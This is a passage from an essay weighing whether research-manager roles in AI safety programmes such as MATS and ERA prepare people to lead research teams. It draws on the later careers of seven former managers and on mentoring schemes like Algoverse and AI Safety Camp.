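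The motives for leading a team differ a bit from those for research management. *What makes for good research managers, mentors, and leaders* opens with the mathematician Richard Hamming's remark that people have to move towards management when their vision is bigger than what they can do alone. A lead with that motive needs other people to carry out an idea and has to learn to care about how they are doing, whereas a research manager starts by caring about them and may never have an idea that needs a team. 80,000 Hours notes that project managers, people managers and executive coaches can be excellent research managers without being great researchers, but most of them would struggle to lead an alignment team unless someone else set the direction.

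A contract is therefore most informative for a researcher who already has research ideas but isn't sure about managing people. If he dreads the weekly meetings by the second month, he learns this before four colleagues depend on him.

### Where former research managers went

If research management prepares people to lead research teams, some former research managers should be leading them by now. Public profiles, written by the people themselves or their employers, cover the careers of seven former research managers. MATS lists three among its current staff, mostly by first name. One surname comes from an older MATS profile, *Nate Delaney-Busch*. Constellation, a Berkeley nonprofit that supports several fellowships, employs two more. The other two are Filan, according to METR's *Daniel Filan*, and Cameron Holmes, according to Holmes's EA Forum profile.

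| Person | Earlier job | Later job |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Filan | Senior research manager, MATS | Technical staff working on risk assessment, METR |
| Cameron Holmes | Senior research manager, MATS | Research manager, alignment team, AI Security Institute |
| Nate Delaney-Busch | Research manager, MATS | Interim scientific director, MATS |
| Cory | Research manager, MATS | Chief of staff, MATS |
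| Keivan | Senior research manager, MATS | Residency programme lead, MATS |
| Morgan Simpson | Research manager, ERA, then senior research manager, Pivotal | Research programme manager, Constellation |
| Henry Sleight | Led MATS's London programme | Special projects, Constellation |

None of the seven clearly leads a research team, with responsibility for both its direction and its people. Holmes comes closest, since research managers at the institute manage alignment researchers, though someone else leads the research. Filan has gone back to technical work, despite his earlier decision. Cory, Keivan, Simpson and Sleight moved into running programmes or organisations. Delaney-Busch's title suggests some authority over research, but a fellowship's mentors choose most of what its fellows study.

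Sleight is the best example for anyone who favours the contract, although it's not clear that he ever had the title of research manager. He studied classics at Oxford, and in *Hi, I'm Henry!* he describes supervising more than 15 projects at once as manager of the Anthropic Fellows Program. In *Hiring*, Sleight (2025) writes that a role like this "helped me break into AI safety research" and lists several papers he worked on. He was recruiting his own team of programme managers at the time, so he had a reason to make the job sound attractive. His experience suggests that the work can bring someone into research, but it doesn't show that the work prepares them to lead it.

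Seven people are too few to settle the question. If one in five former research managers went on to lead a research team, a random group of seven would include none about 21% of the time. This group also isn't random, because MATS's staff page can only show people who stayed at MATS, which makes programme jobs look more common than they are. ERA alone names 18 former research managers, and the table includes at most one of them, Simpson. Griffin has left MATS too, and the recruitment post doesn't mention a new job. People who left the field, or who lead a team at a company that doesn't publish staff profiles, are the hardest to find.

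The visible careers are also hard to credit to research management. Cory spent a decade at Uber building and leading science and research teams before joining MATS, and Keivan is a professor of AI. Some people move from leading teams to research management. MATS's current research managers include someone who led research at a start-up and two others who led teams, one of research engineers and one of data scientists. None of the profiles describes a three-month contract followed by a job as team lead.

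ERA could improve on this evidence in an afternoon by asking its 18 former research managers what they do now, whether anyone reports to them, and who sets the research direction. ERA would still need to compare them with similar people who kept doing research.

### Practising on a smaller scale

Researchers can also try managing people while keeping their jobs. The MATS research manager who sees the work as a career recommends mentoring for Algoverse most strongly. In Algoverse's *AI Research Program*, tuition-paying students work in teams of three or four for 12 weeks, meeting twice a week, and go from finding a problem to submitting a paper. Algoverse promotes its mentors' links with companies such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but the research manager says mentors don't have to be technical experts because other staff fill that role. Mentors manage the people and the schedule, and comment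 on ideas and drafts.

Algoverse mentors also get initial training, a detailed guide and a weekly check-in about how they are doing, which is more attention than new leads usually get. Someone like Jonas might learn more about managing from 24 meetings with one team than from a quick look at five teams, particularly if somebody discusses the meetings with him each week.

AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, offers practice at leading a project. The project lead has to keep a small team making progress on a research question, with no power over anyone's pay, so persuasion and a clear plan matter a great deal. The MATS research manager found this useful preparation. Two other MATS research managers also held project roles at AI Safety Camp, one as a research lead and the other as a project research manager.

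Supervising an intern involves fewer people but more of a lead's responsibilities. The supervisor usually picks the project, checks the work and advises on whether to offer the intern a job. Supervising one intern gives no practice in dividing attention between four people. A supervisor whose intern is very good may also underestimate how difficult managing is.

Mentoring fellows is the closest match to a team lead's research duties. A mentor sets the direction, judges the work and influences whether the fellow can stay on. Mentors at MATS also practise hiring. In winter 2023–24, each accepted between 2.6% and 33% of their applicants, and most set applicants demanding questions or tasks. Neel Nanda asked his applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem. Another mentor, who knew at least one of the applicants, scored everyone in a spreadsheet to avoid favouritism, but found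 this took a lot of time for little benefit.

Rocket and colleagues asked that winter's mentors how much better their mentoring was than if they hadn't mentored on the programme, and the average answer was 18%. It's hard to know what an 18% better mentor does differently, and the fellows didn't rate the change. In the trial by Pfund and colleagues, mentors who took a course also thought they had improved, but the people they supervised didn't reliably notice.

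After the MATS programme, one mentor planned to take on two or three interns at the Center for Human-Compatible AI that summer, and might otherwise have had the confidence for only one or two. The mentor estimated that MATS had put them three to six months ahead in their progress as a mentor. Such estimates of time saved are rare, but this one reflects how many people the mentor felt ready to supervise, and greater confidence doesn't always make someone a better mentor.

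Mentoring took time from existing projects for 74% of the mentors who responded. Many fewer than expected found that it advanced their own research agenda, which MATS attributes to first-time mentors hoping for too much from ten weeks. MATS selects mentors partly on their research agenda and experience, so someone like Jonas would have little chance of being chosen, while a strong researcher like Ruth could apply before she has a team.

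Ruth would still miss some practice, because a research manager would handle many of her fellows' problems with planning, careers and motivation. She could ask to run one fellow's weekly planning meeting while the research manager listens. The research manager could then tell her what she missed, such as clear signs that the fellow didn't mean it when they said everything was fine.
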